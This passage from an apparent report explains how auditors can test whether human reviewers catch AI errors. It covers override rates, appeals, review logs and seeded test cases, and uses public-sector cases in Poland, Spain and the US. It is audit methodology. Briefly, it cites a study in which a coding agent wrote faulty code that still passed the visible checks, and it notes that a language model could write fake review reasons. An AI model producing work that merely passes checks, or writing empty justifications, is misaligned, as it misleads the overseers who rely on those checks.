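The Home Office redacted parts of the user guides, arguing that people could use them to evade immigration control, and the Commissioner agreed. The Commissioner read the withheld material in full, but had to issue a formal notice to get it. Outsiders may therefore be unable to read a public body's override policy even when they know it exists, while a regulator with legal powers can. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group, lists IPIC among the tools that the immigration system is trialling or using.

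### When a wrong acceptance costs the reviewer nothing

The burden of accepting a recommendation, *A*, is also low if nobody finds out about wrong acceptances, or if nobody can complain about them. Poland and Spain are examples.

In 2014 Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk interviewed each person at a computer. According to GISWatch, a publication on digital rights, the computer scored each entry from 0 to 8 and calculated a profile from the total. The profile determined which kinds of help the person could apply for, and the third profile shut people out of most programmes. In a 2018 article for HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, Jędrzej Niklas reported that 2% of the unemployed were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

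Polish clerks could change the profile the tool gave an unemployed person, but they reportedly seldom did, and the rules gave them little reason to. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that unemployed people had no right to appeal their profiles, so no tribunal would reverse a wrong profile that a clerk had accepted. *How context matters* (2025), a study of how the clerks supervised the tool, criticises earlier research for concentrating on the limits of human cognition and finds that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology also shape oversight.

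Clerks may also have been able to disagree without making a formal change. The clerk chose among preset answers, 22 of them for the question about the main obstacle to finding work, according to Niklas. A clerk who thought a profile was wrong could have gone back and picked a different answer, and the software would not have recorded this as an override, although it had the same effect. Where reviewers enter the data themselves, an auditor should compare the first version of each entry with the last.

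Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, examined statistics from 100 labour offices and recommended in 2015 that unemployed people be able to appeal and that the rules have a proper basis in law. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the government should have set out the profiling rules in statute, and the labour offices stopped using the system in 2019. Because the system ended over its legal basis, nobody had to establish how many profiles were wrong, or how many of those a clerk with more time would have corrected.

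Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will suffer it again. A police officer enters her answers to a fixed set of questions, and the software rates her risk from negligible to extreme. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, quotes officials as saying that police accept the score about 95% of the time, although they are trained to overrule it when the evidence warrants. Eticas' external audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, gives the same percentage. But AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces the figure to a 2014 study, so both sources may rely on the same old measurement.

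Officers may have been right to agree with the scores so often, but the outcomes are worrying. According to the interior ministry, about 8% of women with a negligible score and 14% of those with a low score later reported further harm. The Times found that 55 of the 98 killings in a judicial review were of women with one of these two scores. The review establishes that the errors an override might have prevented were sometimes fatal, but it can't show how often low scores are right or whether an officer could have recognised the danger in these cases.

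The model above treats both mistakes as equally bad, and here they are not. If leaving a score too low is nine times as bad as raising it needlessly, an officer should raise it whenever the chance that it is too low exceeds 10%. According to AlgorithmWatch, the rules let officers raise a score by hand, which is the right power to give them. But the score also determines the protection that police provide, from occasional discreet checks to an alarm button for the woman, so an officer who raises it creates work for colleagues. The women are poorly placed to object, since Eticas reports that only 35% knew their score. How much any of this affected officers is unknown, because nobody appears to have varied these conditions and compared the results.

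The Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the programme in January 2025, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). A better questionnaire or formula would reduce the number of wrong scores, but it would not by itself make officers more likely to correct those that remain.

### Defaults and supervisors' approval in the field

These public-sector cases show what override policies look like, but not how much they change decisions. Two American field studies come closer.

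In 2011 Kentucky passed a law that required judges to consult a risk score when setting bail. For defendants with a low or moderate score, the default became release without money bail, and judges had to give a reason for overriding it. The law set no such default for defendants with a high score. In a 2023 version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used this difference to compare similar defendants and estimated that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by about 40% in borderline cases.

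That is a large effect for a recommendation that judges were free to reject. Part of it may arise because a recommendation protects judges from blame, which lowers *A*. The duty to give reasons also raised *K*, so the estimate cannot separate the two. This matters less for an auditor than it might seem, because deployers will often introduce a recommendation and a duty to give reasons together. The rule also pushed judges towards release, as the legislature wanted. An unequal burden steers decisions, and whether that does harm depends on how good the recommendation is.

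The second study concerns a telephone hotline for reports of child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Screeners decide which reports the county should investigate, with the help of a model that scores each report from 1 to 20. Investigation was the default for the highest scores, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to override it. For a time, a technical fault made the software miscalculate some of its inputs, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen.

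In the child welfare evaluation that Green cites, screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. The screeners had information that many reviewers lack, because they heard or read the allegations and could look up a family's history themselves. An approval rule may do little damage where staff have independent information and supervisors listen to them. But the study did not compare offices with and without the rule, so it cannot show how many more errors screeners would have corrected without it.

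### The case for making overrides difficult

There are good reasons to restrict overrides. Reviewers who depart from a fairly accurate model can easily add more errors than they remove, as calculated in the first section. They can also add bias. Albright's earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the lenient default for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk scores. A rule that made overrides harder might have reduced that disparity. Restrictions also help ensure that people in the same position receive the same decision, whichever employee handles the case.

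A modest burden on overriding could even improve reviewers' choices, because they will probably drop the overrides they are least sure about. Take the careful office from the first section, where reviewers make 80 overrides per 1,000 cases, 60 of them right and 20 mistaken, and end with 60 wrong decisions. Suppose a new rule requires written reasons and reviewers make 20 fewer overrides. If 15 of those would have been mistaken, the office ends with 50 wrong decisions. If reviewers instead drop overrides at random, 15 of the 20 would have been right, and the office ends with 70 wrong decisions. The number of overrides is the same in both cases, which is one reason a low override rate alone shows little about the quality of decisions.

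Reviewers are more likely to drop good overrides when the burden of overriding doesn't depend on how sure they are. A reviewer on a temporary contract may not override even with clear evidence of an error, to avoid a supervisor's attention, and one who is behind on the day's files may skip any override that requires typing. Restrictions on overrides do the most damage when the model develops a fault. Reviewers' own mistakes tend to be scattered, but a fault like the one in Allegheny County can affect every case with the same input, and overrides are one of the few ways for a deployer to learn of it.

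A deployer can get most of the benefits of requiring reasons by asking for them whether reviewers accept or override the recommendation. This leaves *K* and *A* about equal and obliges reviewers to open the file before they accept. At two minutes per explanation, though, the careful office's reviewers would spend half an hour a day on their fifteen files, and the rushed office's would need nearly seven hours for two hundred. Reviewers might also paste in the same sentence each time.

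It takes less time to ask for reasons in only a random sample of cases, whichever answer the reviewer gave, and only after the answer is final. If the sample were one file in twenty, the rushed office's reviewers would write for about twenty minutes a day. They could not avoid the task by agreeing with the AI, and they could not read only the sampled files carefully, because they would not know in advance which ones those were. This seems a better default than requiring reasons only for rejections, although none of the field studies here tested it. It would not suit decisions where a wrong override could do far more harm than a wrong acceptance. In those cases, a deployer has a reason to demand more of reviewers who override, and should be able to state it.

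### Warning signs in an override policy

The evidence behind the warning signs varies a good deal, and some rest mainly on reasoning about incentives.

| Feature of the policy | Evidence that it matters | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers must explain rejections but not acceptances | Fairly good for the general effect: in the labelling experiment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting took more effort. Privacy International alleges similar nudges at the Home Office, but nobody has measured their effect | The time each answer takes on the live system |
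| A supervisor must approve departures | Mixed: Allegheny County's screeners still resisted faulty scores under such a rule | How often supervisors refuse, and how long they take |
| The recommendation is an official default that protects whoever follows it | Good for Kentucky judges, though it is unclear how much was due to cover and how much to the duty to give reasons | What happened to staff after past errors of each kind |
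| Departing creates extra work for the reviewer's own team | Plausible for VioGén, but untested | Who carries out and pays for the work that follows each answer |
| Managers discipline or retrain staff who depart often | Indirect: tennis umpires changed their calls once a machine could overturn them in public | Appraisals and warnings that mention overrides |
| Nobody checks acceptances, and the people affected cannot appeal | Poland had no appeal against a profile, but its effect on clerks is unmeasured | Whether routine quality checks include accepted cases |

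The easiest of these tests is probably to time how long it takes to accept a recommendation and how long it takes to reject one. Suppose accepting takes three seconds and rejecting takes four minutes. In the rushed office, a reviewer working an eight-hour day has about two minutes and twenty-four seconds per file, so each rejection uses up the time for more than one and a half files, not counting the time spent reading. An auditor can work this out in an afternoon with a test account and the staff roster.

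## What can override rates, review times and appeals reveal?

An auditor can time how long it takes to accept and to reject a recommendation. This shows how much harder rejecting is, but not how many wrong recommendations reviewers accept. To find that out, the auditor will probably turn to figures the deployer already keeps: how often reviewers override the AI, how long they spend on each case and how many appeals succeed. Careful and careless offices can produce the same figures, so none of them is good evidence without further information.

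### Two offices with the same override rate

Some overrides correct a wrong output and others overturn a right one. In the notation of the first section,

override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

An auditor who has only the override rate has one equation with three unknowns. The two invented offices below each handle 10,000 cases.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate (*e*) | 4% | 20% |
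| Detection rate (*d*) | 75% | 15% |
| Right outputs mistakenly overturned (*f*) | 1% | 1.2% |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers catch | 300 | 300 |
| Right outputs that reviewers overturn | 96 | 96 |
| **Override rate** | **3.96%** | **3.96%** |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers accept | 100 | 1,700 |

Undetected errors amount to 1% of cases in office A and 17% in office B. Having an expert check every override would not distinguish the offices, because 300 of the 396 overrides are right in each office. The offices differ only in the cases where the reviewer agreed with the AI.

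An auditor can learn more from the override rate if they also know *e*, for instance from a model audit on the deployer's own cases. Reviewers cannot catch more errors than the number of cases they override. The share of cases with an undetected error must therefore be at least *e* minus the override rate, and *d* can be at most the override rate divided by *e*. For office B, at least 16.04% of cases contain an undetected error and reviewers catch at most 19.8% of errors, which is close to the truth. For office A, the figures are at least 0.04% and at most 99%, which rules out almost nothing. An override rate far below the AI's error rate is strong evidence that errors are getting through. However, even careful reviewers would have missed some of them, so the calculation gives a minimum for missed errors and does not measure harmful reliance.

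A high override rate is no more reassuring than a low one, because overrides can add errors as well as remove them. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends reading individual cases alongside the figures. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test of how people work with AI must also measure whether they leave correct output alone.

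Reviewers can also agree with an AI often without deferring to it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges who follow an algorithm in some cases and decide as they normally would in the rest, where they may agree with it anyway. Suppose that reviewers agree with an AI in 96% of cases. Under this model, they are deferring in 60% of cases if their own judgement would match the AI's 90% of the time, but in only 20% if it would match 95% of the time. An auditor can't tell how often they defer without knowing what they would decide on their own. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, suggests regularly giving reviewers a case to decide without the algorithm, mainly to keep them alert. Auditors could also use those cases to estimate how often the reviewers' own decisions match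 the AI's.

### When reviewers and the AI disagree

Several medical studies have checked who was right when radiologists and an AI disagreed. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) cites one that covered more than 32,000 scans. Radiologists overrode the AI in about 2% of them and were right nearly nine times in ten. The overrides were clearly worthwhile, but these figures don't measure how many of the AI's errors the radiologists missed. They corrected the AI in about 1.8% of scans, which would be 90% of its errors if it was wrong in 2% of scans, but only 18% if it was wrong in 10%.

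Disagreement rates vary so much between tasks that there is no normal level to compare a deployer with. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compared an AI's output with radiologists' reports on 650 scans and found at least one discrepancy in 84% of them. A specialist who reviewed the scans with discrepancies agreed with the original report in all but two. *Man and machine* (2026) describes an experiment in which judges followed an algorithm's recommendations 70% of the time.

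People with similar override rates can differ in skill, even on the same task. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a Singapore study, found that junior and senior residents each agreed with the AI on about 81% of readings. When they disagreed, the juniors were right 33% of the time and the seniors 37%. Consultants agreed with the AI slightly more often, at 84%, and were right in 45% of their disagreements. An auditor who treated disagreement as a sign of independent judgement would have ranked the consultants last.

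Agreement among reviewers is also a poor sign of accuracy, because people who follow the same AI will tend to agree. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, the radiologists' agreement score rose from 0.52 to 0.74 once they had the AI's help, where 1 is perfect agreement. Their dissent was still valuable, since they were right 76 of the 86 times that at least five of them contradicted the AI.

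*The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* covers 1,143 cases in which radiologists could consult an AI. The radiologist and the AI differed in 144 of them. The AI found 57 fractures that the radiologist missed, and the radiologist found 37 that the AI missed. The paper's error rates imply that the two never missed the same fracture, which would be remarkable. The researchers would also have got this result if they had counted a case as correct whenever the radiologist and the AI agreed.

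An auditor who examines only the cases in which people disagreed with the AI will never find harmful reliance on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which people agreed.

### What a heavy caseload rules out

Caseloads limit how many files reviewers can read in full. A reviewer with 160 cases and 480 minutes in a day has three minutes for each case. If it takes 12 minutes to read a file in full, the reviewer can read at most 40 files a day, or 25% of the cases. The real number will be lower, because the other files take time too. If opening and approving each of those takes 30 seconds, the reviewer can read only 34 in full.

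This limits how many files reviewers can read, but they may catch a larger share of the errors. Suppose the AI is wrong in 16 of the 160 cases. A reviewer who reads 40 files at random will come across about four errors. One who can recognise risky files, perhaps because the software shows a confidence level or because a claim is unusually large, might find twelve. Some errors are also obvious from the first screen. An auditor who finds that reviewers can read only a quarter of the files should therefore ask how they choose which ones.

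Reviewers may spend their time on the wrong cases. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the ICO, a UK regulator, describes employers who required hiring managers to review the scores that an automated tool gave to job applicants. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. The time they spent on high-scoring candidates did nothing to help anyone the tool had wrongly marked down. The ICO considers it a solely automated decision when a candidate is rejected this way, even though a manager clicks to confirm it.

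An average review time can hide very short reviews. A manager who spends three minutes on every application has the same average as one who spends ten and a half minutes on a quarter of them and thirty seconds on the rest. An auditor needs the review time and the AI's recommendation for each case.

The calculation is only as reliable as the 12-minute figure, and the deployer has an interest in a lower one because, if three minutes is enough, the same reviewer can read every file. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) points out that confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is breaking the law. The Dutch Data Protection Authority also says that no single review time is ideal. It suggests going through the process several times with the people who do the work, using synthetic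 data if necessary. The authority had completed its guidelines by the end of July 2025, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

Participants in such a trial should read the original documents. An AI-written summary can shorten the work, but a reviewer who reads only the summary will miss whatever it leaves out.

Short review times are better evidence of whether a reviewer read the file than long ones. A reviewer who approves a recommendation eight seconds after opening a forty-page file did not read it in that time, although a colleague may have read it earlier. A reviewer who takes fifteen minutes may have been reading or may have been away from the desk. Time to a decision is a different measure because it includes waiting. American health insurers now publish how long they take to answer requests for treatment, and the median is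 about a day, but a request could wait in a queue for nearly all of that day and then get two minutes of someone's attention.

### Why successful appeals mislead

Suppose an insurer refuses 100,000 claims, 200 people appeal and 180 of them win. Even if every appeal reached the right answer, we would know only that 180 refusals were wrong and 20 were right. The other 99,800 could be either, so the number of wrong refusals could be anything from 180 to 99,980. The appeals therefore don't show that the insurer is wrong 90% of the time, as a critic might conclude, or that only 0.18% of its refusals were wrong, as the insurer might reply. The same problem affects the disputed claim that nH Predict, a tool that predicts how long patients will need care after leaving hospital, has a 90% error rate.

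Real appeal figures can also be consistent with a wide range of error rates. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the US government's health insurance for older people, and they often require approval before treatment. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), these insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals and won 80.7% of the appeals, at least in part. Even if every appeal reached the right answer, anywhere from 9% to 98% of the refusals could have been wrong.

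A random sample of refusals gives a far more precise answer than appeals do. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) randomly selected 250 refusals from one week in June 2019 and had experts examine the files. It estimated that 13% of refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In the same year, more than eight in ten appeals succeeded. The figures differ so much partly because people don't appeal at random, and those with a strong case are probably more likely to try. KFF also notes that a successful appeal may only mean the first request lacked the right documents. The sample covered refusals in general, so it doesn't show how well anyone was supervising an AI.

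Comparing one insurer's appeals with another's is little better. In 2024, the share of refusals that people appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* points out that people may fail to appeal because they don't know how or fear the consequences. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that large insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the federally run insurance marketplace. In Medicare Advantage, an independent body automatically examines any refusal that the insurer upholds, and the inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to look harder at the first appeal. A high reversal rate may therefore partly reflect a good appeals process. Insurers also don't have to report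 how many appeals they received, so one that reports a 0% reversal rate may have rejected every appeal or received none.

Appeals are more useful as a source of cases to read. An auditor could select refusals where the reviewer accepted the AI's recommendation and the decision was overturned on appeal, then check whether the decisive evidence was already in the file. If it was, the reviewer could have found it, and might have missed it because of their caseload. If the evidence arrived only with the appeal, the reversal doesn't show that the reviewer made a mistake. The inspector general's experts found cases where an insurer said documentation was missing although the existing medical records were sufficient. They also examined refusals to pay for care already given, and attributed most of the wrong ones to system errors or to staff mistakes, such as overlooking a document. Reading appeals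 would still miss payments that were wrongly approved, because the recipients have no reason to appeal.

### Changes over time and differences between reviewers

Comparing an office with its own past avoids some of these difficulties. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and for review times that don't rise as the work becomes more complex. Both are sensible reasons to investigate, but reviewers also get faster with practice and better software.

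A falling override rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose office A's rate drops by half, to about 2%. Its reviewers may have become careless and now catch only 100 of the AI's 400 errors, missing 300. Or the provider may have improved the model so that it makes only 133 errors, of which the reviewers still catch three quarters and miss 33. The override rate is nearly identical in both cases. People also don't always become more deferential with time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research by Stevenson, who found that Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back.

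The override rate is more informative when an auditor knows that the model has changed. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, a trade article, lists a spike in overrides among the events that should prompt closer scrutiny. The absence of a spike can be more worrying. Suppose an update doubles the error rate of office A's model to 8%, but the override rate stays at 3.96%. If *f* is still 1%, reviewers catch 38% of errors instead of 75%, and undetected errors have risen from 1% to about 5% of cases. An auditor who knows when the provider released each update, and how it affected accuracy, can look for this pattern.

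Auditors can also examine changes in incentives, which are usually easy to date. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, and they returned to normal shortly afterwards. This is good evidence that outside pressure can change how often people follow an algorithm. It doesn't establish that the decisions got worse, and the rate of misconduct by defendants before trial hardly changed. An auditor who finds a similar jump after a new performance target should compare teams that received the target with teams that didn't, much as Albright compared Kentucky cases with and without a lenient recommendation. This comparison helps rule out other causes, such as a new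 model or a seasonal change in the cases.

Differences in reviewers' override rates are easiest to interpret when the software assigns cases at random. Each reviewer then sees roughly the same share of wrong outputs, so persistent differences must come from the reviewers. Monthly counts will still vary by chance. In an office with a 3.96% override rate, a typical reviewer who handles 500 cases a month will make about 20 overrides, and anything from 11 to 28 would be unremarkable. A reviewer who makes none in 500 cases is very unlikely to be reviewing the way colleagues do.

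Establishing which reviewers are better is harder. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* found that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. It also found that the other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. A deployer that pushed all its reviewers towards the average override rate would risk suppressing its best reviewers' judgement. *Man and machine* suggests that judges who beat the algorithm may be better at picking out what matters in the additional information they have, but this evidence covers only 62 judges.

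### How people game the records

All of this assumes that reviewers and managers behave as they would if nobody were measuring them. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once an authority uses them for control. Goodhart's law is usually stated in a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

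An override quota is the clearest example. In the rushed office from the first section, the AI is wrong in 100 of every 1,000 cases, and reviewers make ten overrides, five of them right. Suppose a regulator criticises this as rubber-stamping and the manager demands at least 50 overrides per 1,000 cases. Reviewers with no more time than before can comply by overturning another 40 recommendations at random. About four of those recommendations will have been wrong and 36 right, so the office will end with about 132 wrong decisions instead of 100, even though its override rate will look healthy.

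Review times are easy to inflate. A reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else, or open ten files at once so that time is recorded for all of them. If a deployer requires written reasons, reviewers can paste them from a template. Repeated text may be legitimate, since similar cases may deserve the same explanation. Reviewers can also use a language model to write a different plausible reason for every file, so software that searches for duplicates would miss many empty explanations.

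Recording overrides can discourage staff from making them. During the pilot of Poland's profiling tool for unemployed people, a trainer warned staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves, according to research cited by the Dutch Data Protection Authority. The authority also warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the British regulator's audit guidance, advises organisations to log each override and the reasons for it. Such a log could also discourage overrides unless it covers acceptances as well.

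The accounting scholar Michael Power takes the criticism further in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). He argues that auditors increasingly examine an organisation's systems of control instead of the work itself, so organisations learn to produce evidence that they have controls. In some organisations this evidence has little connection to the work. Staff fill in the forms and carry on as before, and the audit mainly provides comfort. In others the audit changes the work, because people start to do whatever the auditor can count.

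A deployer audit could plausibly accept a documented process as proof of real review, or a high count as proof of good work. The trade article on insurance describes a firm whose AI raises its output from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 while the review team stays the same size. The firm cuts the share that people check from 10% to 5%, and can still show an auditor a documented process of human review. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, illustrates the problem with counts. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, and a count of notices processed would have looked excellent. But the EDPS reports that many employees processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded the number of notices issued over their accuracy.

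### Making the records harder to fake

One way to counter Goodhart's law is to use several measures that constrain each other. Suppose the logs show the reviewer with 160 cases a day spending 12 minutes on each. That would take 32 hours in an eight-hour day, so the logged times must overlap because several files were open at once. Likewise, random overrides would meet a quota but lower the share of overrides that turn out to be right. Each additional measure makes a false picture harder to maintain, although a deployer could still satisfy them all with enough effort. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people supervise AI agents, suggests that adding measures has limits. It found that no single behaviour consistently marked effective or ineffective oversight, and that the amount of interaction with the AI was not in itself evidence of effective oversight.

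Auditors can also ask for raw logs, which record each action with its time, instead of the summaries that managers see. A raw log can show that a reviewer had eleven files open at once, approved forty cases in the last ten minutes of a shift or never opened the attached documents. Because the software may not record all of these events, the auditor should first find out which ones it leaves out. Methods for interpreting such logs are still immature. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) proposes a way to infer from usage logs how far a workforce has really adopted AI, but demonstrates it only on synthetic data and describes its thresholds as unvalidated.

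Young would also measure only teams, because scoring individuals would damage the trust that honest data depends on. That concern is serious, but a team average can hide one reviewer who approves everything. A reasonable compromise might be to give the auditor individual records with codes in place of names, and give managers only team results.

Unannounced requests make it harder for managers to prepare for an audit. If an auditor asks for next month's records, managers can lighten the caseload for that month. If the auditor picks a random week from the past year and asks for the complete logs and staff roster, managers can no longer change how anyone worked that week. The deployer could still alter the files, which is a reason to require logs that record later edits. But a surprise request doesn't help much if managers judge staff all year by the figures the auditor checks, because staff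 will already have adapted to them. The auditor then has to test the decisions themselves, either with seeded cases, where the AI's output is known to be wrong, or by having qualified people decide a sample of cases again without seeing the first answer.

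## How can an auditor test directly whether reviewers catch AI errors?

Seeded cases and blind re-review (a second decision by people who haven't seen the first) both give an auditor the right answer for each case, which ordinary records lack. Seeded cases measure the detection rate *d* directly, but only for the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. Blind re-review can find errors nobody expected, but it takes more expert time because most files will be fine.

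### Fake threats at airports

Airports have planted test cases in screeners' everyday work for over twenty years. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described the method, called threat image projection, shortly before the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced it. The system adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image.

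Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested whether these scores reflect how well screeners detect real threats. They analysed 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and compared the scores with covert tests in which recruits tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the fakes also found more of the real items, with the odds of passing a covert test rising by nearly half for each standard deviation in score (a typical difference between screeners). But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the fakes. Reviewers will probably also catch a larger share of seeded AI errors than of real ones, so seeded errors are better for comparing teams or spotting a decline than for estimating the true detection rate.

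Fake threats also help counter people's tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews studies in which people detected a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. At 2%, they also looked at fewer objects and were quicker to answer that there was no target. Reviewers may have the same problem as AI improves, because after two hundred correct recommendations they have little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

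Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to look for a T among L shapes, with a T in only 10% of displays. Mixing in 50 extra displays that all contained a T raised the share of Ts that students found in the ordinary displays. When there were two targets, the benefit depended on how often each appeared in the extra displays, so planting one kind of error may do little to help reviewers catch others.

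*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect among 290 users of a medical labelling platform. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the unlabelled images. When cancerous cells made up half of the test images instead of 20%, participants missed fewer of them in the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms.

Seeding therefore changes the behaviour it measures. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10 of 1,000 cases and an auditor adds 20 cases with seeded errors. Reviewers then see 30 wrong outputs in 1,020 cases, or nearly 3% instead of 1%, and may become more alert. Greater alertness helps applicants during the test, but the measured detection rate will probably be higher than usual. The auditor can limit this distortion by seeding at a low rate, and can check for it with a blind re-review of decisions made before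 the test.

### Building seeded cases for an office

The best errors to plant are ones the AI has already made, with names and details changed, because convincing errors are hard to invent. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes how researchers planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. Their first attempt failed, and they found that good errors required deleting text as well as changing it. In one paper, they deleted the sentence explaining how to calculate the main measure. The equivalent in a benefit office might be an AI summary that leaves out a medical letter. Planted errors should also vary in how convincing they look, because physicians in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues resisted wrong advice far less often when a citation seemed to support it.

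The choice of errors can greatly affect the result. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code which still passed the visible checks. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 tasks, but the share ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. If reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones, a test with equal numbers of each would give a detection rate of 55%. But if three quarters of the AI's real errors are subtle, the true rate is only 37.5%. An auditor can correct for this by weighting the results if re-review has shown how common each kind of error is.

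The test also needs correct outputs with known answers, or a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. *EduPanel* (2026) included both planted errors and correct outputs when experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the errors and disagreed with 10% of the correct outputs. If they had overridden the AI every time they disagreed, the formula in the first section implies that they would have improved on it only if it was wrong in more than about 19% of cases. Experts often recognised a problem without changing their own rating, so an auditor should score both the final decision and any doubts.

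Reviewers shouldn't be able to recognise the tests. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) found that about one fake threat in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. They estimated that screeners would have missed 12.8% of fakes instead of 11.7% if none had been badly aligned, so the effect was small. In *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, Hund, Neuman and colleagues (2019) report that between 2015 and 2018 a Houston crime laboratory completed 901 mock cases disguised as real ones, and analysts recognised only 51. A deployer could check whether its own tests are recognisable by asking reviewers from another office to pick out the seeded cases from among real ones.

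No seeded case should affect a real person. If an auditor altered the AI's output on a live application, a reviewer who missed the error might refuse someone a benefit. The auditor should use fictitious applicants, keep the list of them outside the department, and have the software block any payment, letter or fraud report that a decision would trigger. The auditor should test the block in a trial run. Seeded cases also take reviewers' time away from real applicants, which is another reason to keep the number low.

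### How many seeded errors are enough?

Suppose reviewers catch all 59 seeded errors in a test. If their true detection rate were 95%, the chance of this would be 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or about 0.049, and at any lower rate it would be smaller. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the detection rate is at least 95%. At the same confidence level, the auditor would need 29 catches without a miss to support a rate of at least 90%, and 299 to support at least 99%.

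A team that catches 99% of errors still has about a 45% chance of missing at least one of 59 and failing the test. To allow one miss at the same confidence, the auditor needs to seed 93 errors. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and representative. An auditor would learn little about the office from 59 copies of the same mistake, or from 59 cases sent to the best reviewer.

Distinguishing a good office from a very bad one takes fewer cases. Reviewers in the first section's careful office catch 60% of errors, and those in the rushed office catch 5%. If each office received 60 seeded errors, the careful reviewers would catch about 36, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 72%, and the rushed reviewers would catch about 3, with an interval of roughly 1% to 14%. If each office has ten reviewers and 2% of files contain a seeded error, the rushed office would review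 60 seeded errors in a day and a half, and the careful office in about twenty working days.

Scoring individual reviewers takes much longer. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. Screeners needed about 100 fake threats to reach a reliability of 0.7, enough for a rough indication. On average, they needed 214 to reach 0.8, the recommended minimum when a score has consequences such as compulsory retraining, and 481 to reach 0.9. A reviewer in the careful office would need over a year to complete 100 seeded cases.

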